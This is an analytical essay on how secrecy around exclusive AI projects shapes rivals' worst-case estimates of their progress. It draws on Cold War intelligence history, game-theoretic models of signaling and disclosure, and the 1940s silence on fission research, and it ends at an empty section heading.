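# Secrecy of exclusive AI projects and rivals' worst-case inferences

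## What an exclusive AI project is and what its rivals can see

An exclusive AI project is an effort by one state or company to build advanced AI while keeping its results, and often its progress, closed to rivals. A handful of companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest AI systems. Each company trains a model (the program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude) on thousands of specialized chips. After testing the model, the company decides whether to sell access to it, publish it so that anyone can run it, or keep it for internal use.

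Several of these companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people at any mental task. Some officials and researchers think the first to build it could gain a military advantage that nobody else could undo. Even the possibility gives rivals a strong reason to want to know how far a closed project has got. They usually can't find out directly, so they act on estimates. Secrecy might lead them to overestimate the project's progress or to miss a real danger. More openness might calm a race, though it might also show a trailing rival how far behind it is.

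### A national project and a corporate one

The best-known proposal for a national AI project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The report defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. The government would fund the project through multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The project would also receive a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority rating for orders, so that suppliers would fill its orders first. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

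The recommendation does not address secrecy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that he had contracts with industry in mind, and he cited the Apollo program, which was very public, alongside the Manhattan Project. So a national AGI project need not be exclusive, though later writers mostly expect it would be. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race would force development to happen quickly and in secret. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" that aims for unilateral American control over AI development worldwide, which is hard to reconcile with showing rivals the work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, outlines how such a project might run and includes a division that tracks adversaries' AI progress.

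Exclusive AI projects already exist in corporate form. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks, presented the company's most capable model to date. Anthropic did not put it on general release. Four months later, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had an internal model, apparently stronger than anything in its Mythos line, and no plans to release it at all. Staff were using it "heavily" for coding, generating data and work in which the model acts on its own.

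### Five things a project can hide

The developer of an exclusive AI project can keep some facts about it secret and publish others. They can hide that the project exists, what it is for, how far it has got, how it works, or how carefully they are handling the risks.

A large project's existence is the hardest thing about it to hide. Katzke and Futerman call secret development "likely impossible given the scale required", and Barnett and Scher think current projects are fairly visible because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, though they add that this could change. This reasoning applies better to a national program than to a single model. A company that runs many training jobs in the same buildings can add one more without outsiders noticing, and the public learned of Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it.

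A project's purpose is harder to see, because a data center that trains a shopping assistant can also train a military planning tool. The chapter behind the Commission's proposal, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" in China to develop advanced AI models. Calling them "ostensibly" private is already a judgment about hidden purpose. But Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would look quite different from civilian AI work. If they are wrong, inspectors could count every chip in a country and still not know what the chips were for.

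The most important distinction here is between a project's progress and its methods, which are easy to confuse. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it published the model's scores and let people use it, but kept the details of its training secret. Rivals could measure how far behind they were but didn't know how o1 had been trained, so they tried to find out. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capability, o1 held the top place for a little over three months. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyzes the AI industry, describes this as a regular cycle in which other labs identify the advance, reverse-engineer it and close the gap.

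A lab might train a model using widely known methods, find that it works far better than expected, and tell nobody. Its rivals would know the methods but not what they can produce, so they would have to guess where they stand in the race. A lab that hides its method instead leaves them with an engineering problem. The case for openness about capability depends on developers being able to publish their progress while keeping their methods secret, which is possible in principle.

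Safety practice means how thoroughly a project tests its systems and restrains them. Rivals care because a system that escapes its builder's control may harm them too, and because a developer who suspects that a competitor is skipping tests may decide to skip its own to keep up. Disclosure to a government does not settle either worry for a foreign rival. The Chinese government, for example, learned nothing from a 2023 presidential order that, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts, required American developers of the largest models to give the US government the results of their safety tests until it was revoked in January 2025.

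### The internal capability gap in late 2026

The internal capability gap is the difference in capability between a developer's unreleased systems and its public ones. Some gap is normal because testing takes time. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while holding back, for months, another model that could perform at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition.

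The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives results from Anthropic's August 2026 report on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's own researchers. The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Mythos 5, the top named model at the time, scored 50.3%, and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Model 2 was thus 8 to 12.5 points ahead, though a test on which an older model beats its successor is probably too noisy to support fine distinctions. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one to Mythos earlier in the year. It also said it was less confident than in previous reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability, so the measured gap could be too small.

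By November the descriptions were much stronger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones, and arguments over whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies permanently. The sources were anonymous, many were alarmed about safety, and they gave no scores. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. The companies' statements to Mills covered their safety precautions but not how far the unreleased models were ahead of the public ones.

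Nobody outside the companies has measured this gap, but the models that outsiders can test offer a rough yardstick in months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Apart from GPT-4, which led for roughly a year, no released model has led for much longer than three months. If "far more powerful" means even one such step, a leading company's private models are as far ahead of its public ones as the public leaders are ahead of the models behind them. Public rankings don't show this gap, but as of late 2026 it is real and probably larger than the August figures suggest.

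Voluntary disclosure reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it, partly because it is infrequent and delayed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), these risk reports come out three to six months apart, and the August edition covered events only up to July 15. A project could gain and lose a lead as long as o1's between reports.

Rivals may not know why a lab is holding a model back, just as they may not know how strong it is. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. thezvi lists other plausible reasons: the model might be specialized for internal work, too dangerous to sell, or likely to speed up competitors. A rival can't tell which reason is true, and their implications for it are very different. An AI analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that if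 Anthropic did not commit to pausing internally, this "would most likely propel them to reach AGI first".

### The security dilemma and race pressure

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Suppose the United States moves its best AI work into a single guarded project, mainly to stop China from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Beijing would see a rival that has pooled its resources and hidden its work. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, concludes that this would probably make theft harder but give China more reason to attempt it. China might also centralize its own efforts in response. Forethought says it can't tell which effects would be strongest.

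Katzke and Futerman describe a harsher version. They accept, for the sake of argument, the view of racing advocates that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. A nuclear-armed rival that shared this view would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence, and perhaps to attack the data centers before the work was done. But they argue that each state would still prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if it expected the other to, a situation they call a trust dilemma. Whether the states race then depends largely on what each believes about the other, and secrecy affects those beliefs.

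Race pressure is the incentive to develop AI faster, or with less care, because a rival may get there first. Forethought's researchers treat the size of the lead as the main influence on it. A country far ahead has time to slow down for safety work at the critical moment, unlike one that is barely ahead, so speeding up now to build a lead could reduce racing later. But governments act on the lead they think they have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so two sides are likely to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. Even the side that is ahead may not know by how much, and Barnett and Scher list measuring America's lead among their open research questions.

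### The argument for openness

These ideas combine into an argument against closed projects, with four premises:

1. Closure leaves rivals uncertain about how capable the project is.
2. Uncertain rivals assume the worst. They make a worst-case inference, which means that they take the most dangerous capability consistent with the evidence as the basis for planning.
3. The worst case makes them speed up, or take less care, or both.
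4. Openness about the project's real capability would correct the estimate and so relieve the pressure.

Kuiken's account of the 2024 proposal illustrates the second and third premises. In the Axios interview he recalled telling his fellow commissioners that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is and how quickly it is moving. He said they should start the project rather than rely on the intelligence agencies to announce that China had pulled ahead. Yet the USCC's chapter found that the United States led the world in AI models at the time and that China was having mixed success across the main parts of the competition. Kuiken was planning for a China more advanced than the Commission estimated, which a planner can have good reasons to do. Rendall and colleagues, writing two years after the proposal, judge that China does not yet appear bent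 on racing to superintelligence.

The argument needs all four premises, and any one could be false even if the others are true. Rivals may learn enough from chip purchases, leaks and spies to estimate the project's capability reasonably well. They may respond to secrecy with complacency instead of fear. A country already working as fast as it can cannot speed up, and an honest disclosure might reveal a lead large enough to justify panic. Each premise therefore needs its own test, using evidence from the wartime atomic bomb projects, the missile gap, the first reconnaissance satellites and Israel's undeclared arsenal, as well as formal models of how racers behave when they can and can't see one another's capability.

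## Worst-case inference and when it is reasonable

Kuiken's advice to expect surprises from China was about what to prepare for, which is a separate question from how far China had got. Arguments about secret programs often confuse these questions. A planner can reasonably prepare for a rival much stronger than the one they expect, and secrecy widens the gap between the two.

### Estimates, hedges and inflation

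Suppose an intelligence agency wants to know how many missiles a rival has. It can't count them, but it has some idea of how likely each possible number is. Its most-likely estimate is the number with the highest probability. Its average weights every number by its probability, so even a small chance of an enormous arsenal can raise the average a lot. Its median is the number that the actual count is equally likely to be above or below.

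A worst-case inference ignores how unlikely the most dangerous possibility is. Someone who hedges also prepares for more than they expect, but bases how much more on the probabilities and the costs. If an agency sees a 1% chance that a rival has 1,000 missiles and is otherwise sure that the rival has no more than 200, worst-case inference means preparing for 1,000. A hedger might prepare for 200 and accept the 1% risk.

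In practice the line is hard to draw, because evidence rarely rules anything out completely and somebody has to decide which possibilities are too remote to count. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA, describes Cold War analysts as "hedging, with a bias toward the most plausible worst-case threat". It also gives an example of how little readers learn from being told only that something is possible. In December 1950 the American agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their agreed written judgment with any dissents recorded, that they could not disregard the possibility that Moscow had already decided on general war. In January 1952 they judged it unlikely that Moscow would deliberately start one that year. The same evidence could support both statements, but only the later one gave any idea of how likely war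 was.

Threat inflation means estimating or publicly describing a rival's capability as greater than the evidence available at the time warrants. An estimate that later proves wrong is not necessarily inflated. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) points out that a perception can be judged against what later proved true or against what was reasonable at the time, and that the two tests often give different results. His example is Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat who concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the status quo. Vansittart was right, but Jervis doubts that he had better evidence or reasoning than the officials who disagreed with him.

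Someone who always prepares for the 90th percentile of their beliefs will over-prepare about nine times in ten, even if those beliefs are sound. A long historical record of threats that never arrived is therefore weak evidence that the threats were inflated. Worst-case inference is misused when an official presents the planning figure as the estimate, for example by telling the public that a rival has 200 missiles when the evidence supports only that it might.

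### The arithmetic of preparing for too much

Garthoff reports that analysts leaned toward the worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance".

Call the rival's true strength $X$ and the strength the planner prepares for $q$. Each unit by which the planner falls short costs $c_u$, and each unit of excess costs $c_o$. Adding one more small unit to the plan saves $c_u$ if the rival turns out to be stronger than $q$, and wastes $c_o$ if it doesn't. The planner should keep adding units as long as

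$$c_u \times P(X > q) \;>\; c_o \times P(X \le q)$$

The two sides balance when

$$P(X \le q) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

The best plan is a quantile of the planner's beliefs, and which quantile depends on how much worse it is to fall short than to overshoot. If falling short is nine times as bad, the planner should prepare for the 90th percentile. If the two are equally bad, the planner should prepare for the median.

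A rival that outsiders can observe fairly well might have a strength of 15, 18, 20, 22 or 25, all equally likely. Preparing for 22 covers only 80% of the possibilities, and the 9-to-1 ratio requires at least 90%, so the plan has to be 25. Its expected loss is 5, compared with 8 for preparing for 22 and 14 for preparing for 20.

A secretive rival might have a strength of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 200, again all equally likely. The median is still 20, but the 90th percentile is now 200. Preparing for 200 has a high expected loss of 144, but preparing for 20 would have an expected loss of 384. Secrecy has therefore raised the planned level of preparation eightfold.

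| Equally likely strengths | Median | Average | Plan at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 18, 20, 22, 25 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 0, 10, 20, 50, 200 | 20 | 56 | 200 |

The plan goes up in the middle row even though the secretive rival's median and average are both 20, the same as the well-observed rival's. So the increase doesn't require the secretive rival to look stronger on average, as it does in the 200 case.

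With only five possibilities, a planner who treats falling short as nine times as bad as overshooting should prepare for the worst case, so the two methods give the same answer. They give different answers at other ratios. At 3 to 1, the planner facing the secretive rival should prepare for 50. If overshooting were nine times as bad as falling short, secrecy would lower the plan from 15 to 0. The claim that uncertain rivals assume the worst therefore depends on their fearing a shortfall more than an excess.

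The calculation also depends heavily on the top of the range, where the evidence is usually weakest. If an inspector could rule out only 200, and the other four values remained equally likely, the plan would fall from 200 to 50. A secretive rival might therefore relieve much of the pressure by disclosing only what it cannot do.

### What the two mistakes cost

The hard part is judging how harmful each kind of error would be. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state's vulnerability largely determines how suspicious it should be. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor on the Continent to show its intentions because the sea gave it time, but Austria had strong neighbors on all sides and could not wait. American officials disagreed about how vulnerable their own country was when they debated whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents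 of a crash program thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought that if the Soviets got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Like those advocates, anyone who believes that the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage will want to prepare for a very high percentile.

People tend to understate the harm of overestimating a threat. Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, argued that when in doubt about Soviet intentions the United States should build up its arms. If the Soviets were aggressive it would need the weapons, and if they weren't it would only have wasted money. Jervis thinks this leaves out the main harms, which are lost cooperation and a greater risk of needless arms races and wars. Garthoff similarly criticizes the intelligence agencies for treating Soviet forces as a fixed quantity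 to be measured, and almost never considering that the Soviets might be building partly in response to what the United States built.

The quantile rule has the same flaw, since it takes the rival's strength as given. Suppose each unit of preparation costs 1 and each unit of shortfall costs 10. Building one unit too few is still 9 times as costly as building one too many, because the planner saves the price of the missing unit. If the rival adds half a unit for every unit the planner builds, each new unit closes only half a unit of the gap. The planner should then aim to cover the 80th percentile of the rival's original strength instead of the 90th, and has to build twice as much to cover any given level. Matching a rival that started at 22 would take 44 units, because the rival would also have grown to 44. If the rival added more than nine-tenths of a unit for each unit the planner built,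 preparing would not be worth the money.

### Mistaken hostility

The harm from falling short also depends on what the rival would do with its lead, and therefore on its motives. Jervis contrasts two ways in which misjudged motives can lead to war. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each mistakes the other for a menace and relies on threats, which confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, and their attempts at compromise encourage it. Jervis thinks people who argue over these models mostly disagree about what a particular rival wants.

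Jervis believes that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders know that their own intentions are peaceful and assume that everyone else knows it too. As American troops advanced toward the Chinese border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene to defend itself, because it understood that the United States was no threat. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility. A government that closes its AI laboratories to outsiders to prevent theft could easily make Acheson's mistake and assume that other countries know it means no harm.

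The generalization is based on cases, though, and Jervis notes that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relationships. Some famous errors also went the other way. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

A spiral doesn't require a mistake. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, shows that a military build-up gives other states rational grounds for fear even when neither side has a psychological bias, because an aggressive state is more likely to build up than a peaceful one. Correcting the biases that Jervis describes would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

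### Can a state learn what its rival wants?

Realists in the tradition of Kenneth Waltz explain state behavior by the lack of any authority above states. They defend worst-case planning as prudent because war can destroy a state, nobody can be certain of another state's intentions, and a state that fails to protect itself can't count on anyone else to do it. Brooks's *Dueling Realisms* describes their view as planning based on the possibility of conflict rather than its probability.

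The argument for worst-case inference rests mostly on the difficulty of knowing a rival's intentions. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behavior reliably reveals its intentions. He gives a shorter version in an International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Only a handful of people know a great power's plans for using force, and they have reasons to lie about them. Even a correct reading may become outdated when leaders are replaced or change their minds. So states look to what their rivals could do. This is harder to judge for a closed AI project than for a fleet of warships, because the developer is hiding the capability itself.

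Brooks replies that these reasons don't compel worst-case planning. Preparing for everything is expensive, and a rational government that thinks an attack unlikely may accept a little more danger in exchange for a stronger economy. This seems right, because doubt about a rival's intentions justifies assuming some chance of hostility, but not certainty.

Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* argues that a state's best strategy depends on its motives, material circumstances and information, above all what it knows about its adversary's motives. Writing about the United States and China in GW Research (2011), Glaser accepted that the security dilemma could lead two states seeking only security into armed conflict, especially when preparing to defend looks just like preparing to attack. Mearsheimer (2019), another realist, objects that the theory is normative and not explanatory.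 That is a fair limit on what the theory can predict, because showing that worst-case planning is often unwise doesn't show that governments avoid it.

Kydd worked out how a state might learn a rival's motives. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains and tests a later model of his, in which two states meet twice and each time choose to cooperate or defect. Each state is benign or hostile, and only it knows which. If both defect, both score 0. A state that cooperates while the other defects scores −1. A benign state scores 2 when both cooperate and 1 when it defects while the other cooperates. For a hostile state, those two scores are reversed. If the states met only once, a benign state should cooperate only if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to be benign.

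Meeting twice lets states cooperate at higher levels of distrust. A hostile state gives up more by holding back in the first round, because it values the gain it passes up more than a benign state does. Some first-round stakes are therefore too large for a hostile state to pass up but small enough for a benign one to risk. With these payoffs, if each side puts the chance that the other is benign at one in three, a first round worth between two-thirds and twice as much as the second will separate the two kinds of state. If the chance is one in ten, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.25 times the second round. Kydd concludes that benign states can always find a way to reassure each other, however distrustful they are. That is true in his model, but very distrustful states have only a small range of first-round stakes that will work.

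Yoder and Haynes ran the game for small sums of money with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. The results went in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals came from benign players. When it was worth twice the second, nearly 85% did. Players also trusted the costlier signals more. But they cooperated much less than the model predicted. When players knew that the other had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at stakes in the middle of the range.

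Students playing for about a dollar differ greatly from governments, and the researchers deliberately chose conditions favorable to cooperation. I expect real rivals to find cooperation harder, since nobody tells them the odds that the other side is benign. The result still counts against strict worst-case reasoning, because people did learn from restraint that required a sacrifice. It also suggests that a gesture must involve a sacrifice to be informative. A hostile developer could also publish a weak model while hiding a much stronger one, because it would give up little by doing so.

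### When a larger threat discourages

In the arithmetic so far, a stronger rival has always justified more preparation, but the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* that an inflated estimate of a threat can discourage a response. A government may decide not to match the threat if doing so would cost more than it is worth. He says this was Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's main argument for not building a thick defense against Soviet missiles. An underestimate can also encourage a program. By his account, American planners in the early 1950s justified ambitious projects with estimates that understated the importance of long-range missiles and fusion weapons. More accurate estimates might have made the projects look futile.

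Wohlstetter also ridiculed a 1958 study that imagined the Soviet Union building 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West building half a million in return. At the going price, the Western missiles would have cost more than the annual output of the United States, and the government would have found a better use for the money long before building that many.

His objection changes the quantile rule's assumption that the planner's loss grows with every unit of shortfall, without limit. Suppose instead that losing costs a fixed 100, however far behind the loser finishes, and that each unit of preparation costs 1. Against the well-observed rival, the planner should still prepare for 25. Against the secretive one, preparing for 200 would cost twice as much as losing. The best plan is now 20, with a 40% chance of defeat, so secrecy has lowered the plan slightly.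 But if losing costs 1,000, preparing for 200 is the best choice again.

A high estimate of a rival's progress should discourage a state if it could survive losing and only fully matching its rival would help. It should spur the state on if defeat would be ruinous, or if partial progress would still give it some protection. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* models races that arise when two states have a conflict of interest and at least one may be unable to bear the strain of higher military spending. In that model, a state that showed it could easily afford to continue might persuade its rival to stop.

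Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find a similar split in a formal model. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut back on safety to win. In one of their historical examples, the United States thought it was behind in missiles in the late 1950s and built faster. In another, Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to pursue nuclear weapons but did not race to build them, which the researchers attribute partly to a gap so wide and well known that racing would have been futile. The second example is less convincing, since countries also stay out of nuclear races because they fear retaliation or want civilian technology from abroad.

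For advanced AI, conditions in late 2026 mostly favor worst-case inferences spurring rivals to race harder. The developers closest behind the leader trail by only months and have good reason to think they can catch up, and many of the people urging governments to race believe that losing would be ruinous. Disclosing that the leader was years ahead might change rivals' belief that they can catch up, but it would not change the belief that losing would be ruinous, and a state that gave up on catching up might turn to sabotage instead.

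## What a rival infers from silence

Rivals can draw inferences from a project's silence. Silence is evidence of strength if strong projects keep quiet more often than weak ones, and of weakness if the reverse is true. According to a well-known argument in economics, observers should always count silence against whoever keeps it. This argument applies fairly well to sellers but poorly to armed rivals.

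### Why sellers disclose

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose an AI company has privately tested a new model. Customers know the model scored 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, think all five scores equally likely, and will pay in proportion to the score they expect. The company can either publish its true score, with proof and at no cost, or say nothing.

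If customers expected every company to stay silent, they would value a silent company's model at the average, 60. A company with 80 or 100 would then do better by publishing. Customers can work this out, so they would take silence to mean 20, 40 or 60, with an average of 40. The company with 60 would then gain by publishing too. That leaves 20 and 40, with an average of 30, so the company with 40 would also publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends when only the company with 20 has no reason to publish, and customers can deduce its score anyway.

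This process stops early if customers aren't sure the company has a score to hide. Suppose half of all companies have no usable result, whatever the quality of their models. Customers would then value a silent company at about 51, because many silent companies are average, and those with scores of 20 or 40 can hide among them. An AI lab could be in a similar position. By August 2026 Anthropic's most concrete tests had stopped registering gains, so even an honest developer may not know how strong its model is.

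Unravelling also requires customers to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested a simple version of the game in an experiment. Unravelling was incomplete because people disclosed favorable private information but withheld unfavorable information. Many of the people receiving the disclosures assumed that withheld information was better than it was, unless they got repeated feedback, which governments rarely get when estimating a secret program.

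### Why armed rivals keep quiet

Like the sellers, enemies do sometimes show what they have. In September 1862 about 24,000 Confederate troops surrounded a far smaller Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) describes how the Union commander, John Wilder, refused to surrender based on the enemy's claims alone and asked to see the force for himself. A Confederate general rode with him along the lines and let him count the guns. Wilder surrendered, and the two sides avoided a battle.

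The ride did the Confederates little harm because Wilder was trapped and could do almost nothing with what he had seen. Usually an enemy can use the information. In Lindsey's model, an attacker has two plans and the defender must guess which one to guard against. Suppose a correct guess halves the attacker's chance of winning. A strong attacker with a good secret plan might win 80% of the time against a defender who guesses wrong and 40% against one who guesses right. A weak attacker without such a plan might win 40% and 20% of the time. Both gain from keeping the defender ignorant, and the gain can exceed what either would get by proving its strength and negotiating. The Allies were weak in this sense in the Mediterranean in 1943, since they had no good alternative to invading Sicily. They invented an army poised to attack Greece, and the Germans moved some forces away from Sicily.

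A strong state may want to look weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) shows that a state that expects to fight might hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise, even though displaying that strength could get it a better deal.

A project may also stay silent because it fears how rivals would react to disclosure. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) notes that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s and none in the late 1990s, and appears to have cultivated ambiguity in both periods. When he told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought it would embolden his enemies to attack.

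In one model, a big power faces a small one that may have armed itself in secret. Inspectors could establish the truth perfectly and at almost no cost. A small power that proves it is unarmed invites attack if the big power's leader is an opportunist, who attacks only when it looks safe. One that proves it is armed might also provoke an attack, because the big power may take the disclosure as a sign that the small power's government is reckless and could share the weapons with terrorists. Refusing inspection can therefore be the small power's best choice whether or not it is armed.

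The model also implies that the two countries can both be better off with ambiguity than with openness under some conditions. Doubt about whether a small power has weapons protects it when it is unarmed, which gives it less reason to arm. If inspections removed the doubt, it might decide to build the weapons. This result depends on the big power being unable to promise that it won't attack an unarmed neighbor, so it applies more naturally to a state that fears a preventive strike than to two companies competing for customers.

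When both the weakest and the strongest rivals hide their strength, silence increases the spread of possibilities without changing the average. Suppose a rival's military strength is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and only rivals at 40, 60 or 80 disclose it. A silent rival is then at either 20 or 100. The average is still 60, but a planner who thinks falling short is three times as bad as overshooting should now prepare for 100 instead of 80.

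### Secrets that states create

In these models one side already knows something that the other doesn't. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, ask where such secrets come from. In their model, two states start with no private information, choose how much to arm, and then bargain. A predictable choice is hard to sustain, because a state assumed to be heavily armed could save money by secretly building less, and a state assumed to be weak could gain by secretly building more. The states therefore have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about their arms, even though this creates a risk of war. According to Lindsey, war disappears from the model if the states can perfectly reveal their arms.

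Emery-Xu and colleagues group this work with Kydd's model of arms races, but in Kydd's model a state mainly hides how much military spending it can bear. A state that claims to be rich may demand concessions. If a skeptical rival refuses, both sides arm, and the spending reveals whether the first state was bluffing. The race is wasteful, but it reduces uncertainty about relative power and may make war less likely. Whether an AI race would do the same depends on what outsiders can see. They can infer from a country's data center construction that it can afford to compete, but not how good its unreleased models are.

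### When states reveal what they have

States reveal some of their secret capabilities. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, suggest that the decision to reveal one should depend on whether the state has a substitute for it and how easily a rival could counter it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because the Soviet Union could have responded by building quieter submarines. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost.

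In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration exposed Soviet lies about the shooting down of a Korean airliner by disclosing that it had intercepted Soviet air defense communications. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the administration could expect the Soviet air defense bureaucracy to resist an expensive overhaul. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) likewise finds that states in long peacetime competitions are more likely to signal a capability if they can potentially duplicate it and if the adversary may struggle to respond.

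They may also be able to reveal a capability without explaining it. Holmes (2020), reviewing that article in *Article Review 145*, gives the example of a state that proves it can hit ships from a certain distance but withholds the technical data on the missile. Green and Long think the United States managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union see that stealth worked while feeding it false information about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

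By these criteria, an AI developer can publish a model's test scores fairly safely, since nobody can reconstruct a model from its scores. It has more reason to hide a training method that competitors could copy in weeks, or a cyberweapon that stops working once the target fixes the flaw it exploits. A developer with something valuable therefore normally keeps quiet about its methods, and outsiders can infer little from this silence about how valuable the work is.

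Disclosure is ambiguous too. Jensen finds in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that a state may reveal a secret capability during a crisis to compensate for weakness on the battlefield, so a sudden display of an impressive system might mean that a rival's other forces are struggling.

### The missing fission papers

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. Flyorov had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without anything hitting them, so he knew what sort of papers to expect. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume nuclear research and build a bomb.

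He was right about the weapons, but American journals had stopped publishing fission research before the United States had much of a weapons program to hide. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) traces this silence to the physicists themselves. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York who feared a Nazi bomb, tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on chain reactions. The plan nearly worked, but it failed when a French team led by Frédéric Joliot declined to join and published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, a number that helps determine whether a chain reaction is possible.

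In June 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks the committee was keeping all sensitive American fission work out of print. The government took no part, though at an April meeting of its uranium committee an admiral had suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. The uranium committee itself was "all but inactive". A Soviet reader who noticed the gap in late 1940 and inferred a huge American bomb project would have been wrong. The silence showed that physicists thought a bomb might be possible and feared who might build it.

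The letter's influence is also less certain than the story suggests. Scientific Russia's popular account, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, gives only the year of the letter, 1942, and offers no evidence that Stalin read it. It places Flyorov's recall from the front in 1943, when intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Soviet spies were supplying separate, more direct evidence, so the letter may have reinforced a decision officials were already moving toward. The missing papers gave one well-informed physicist the right idea, but that doesn't mean they started the Soviet bomb project.

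The Americans' silence still helped them by hiding a method, even if it hinted that there was something to hide. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish. German scientists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

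Publishing had also alerted rivals. After the French paper appeared in April 1939, scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about uranium, and official research began in both countries. By then, the physicists had little chance of hiding every clue, whether they kept publishing or stopped.

### Reading silence in AI

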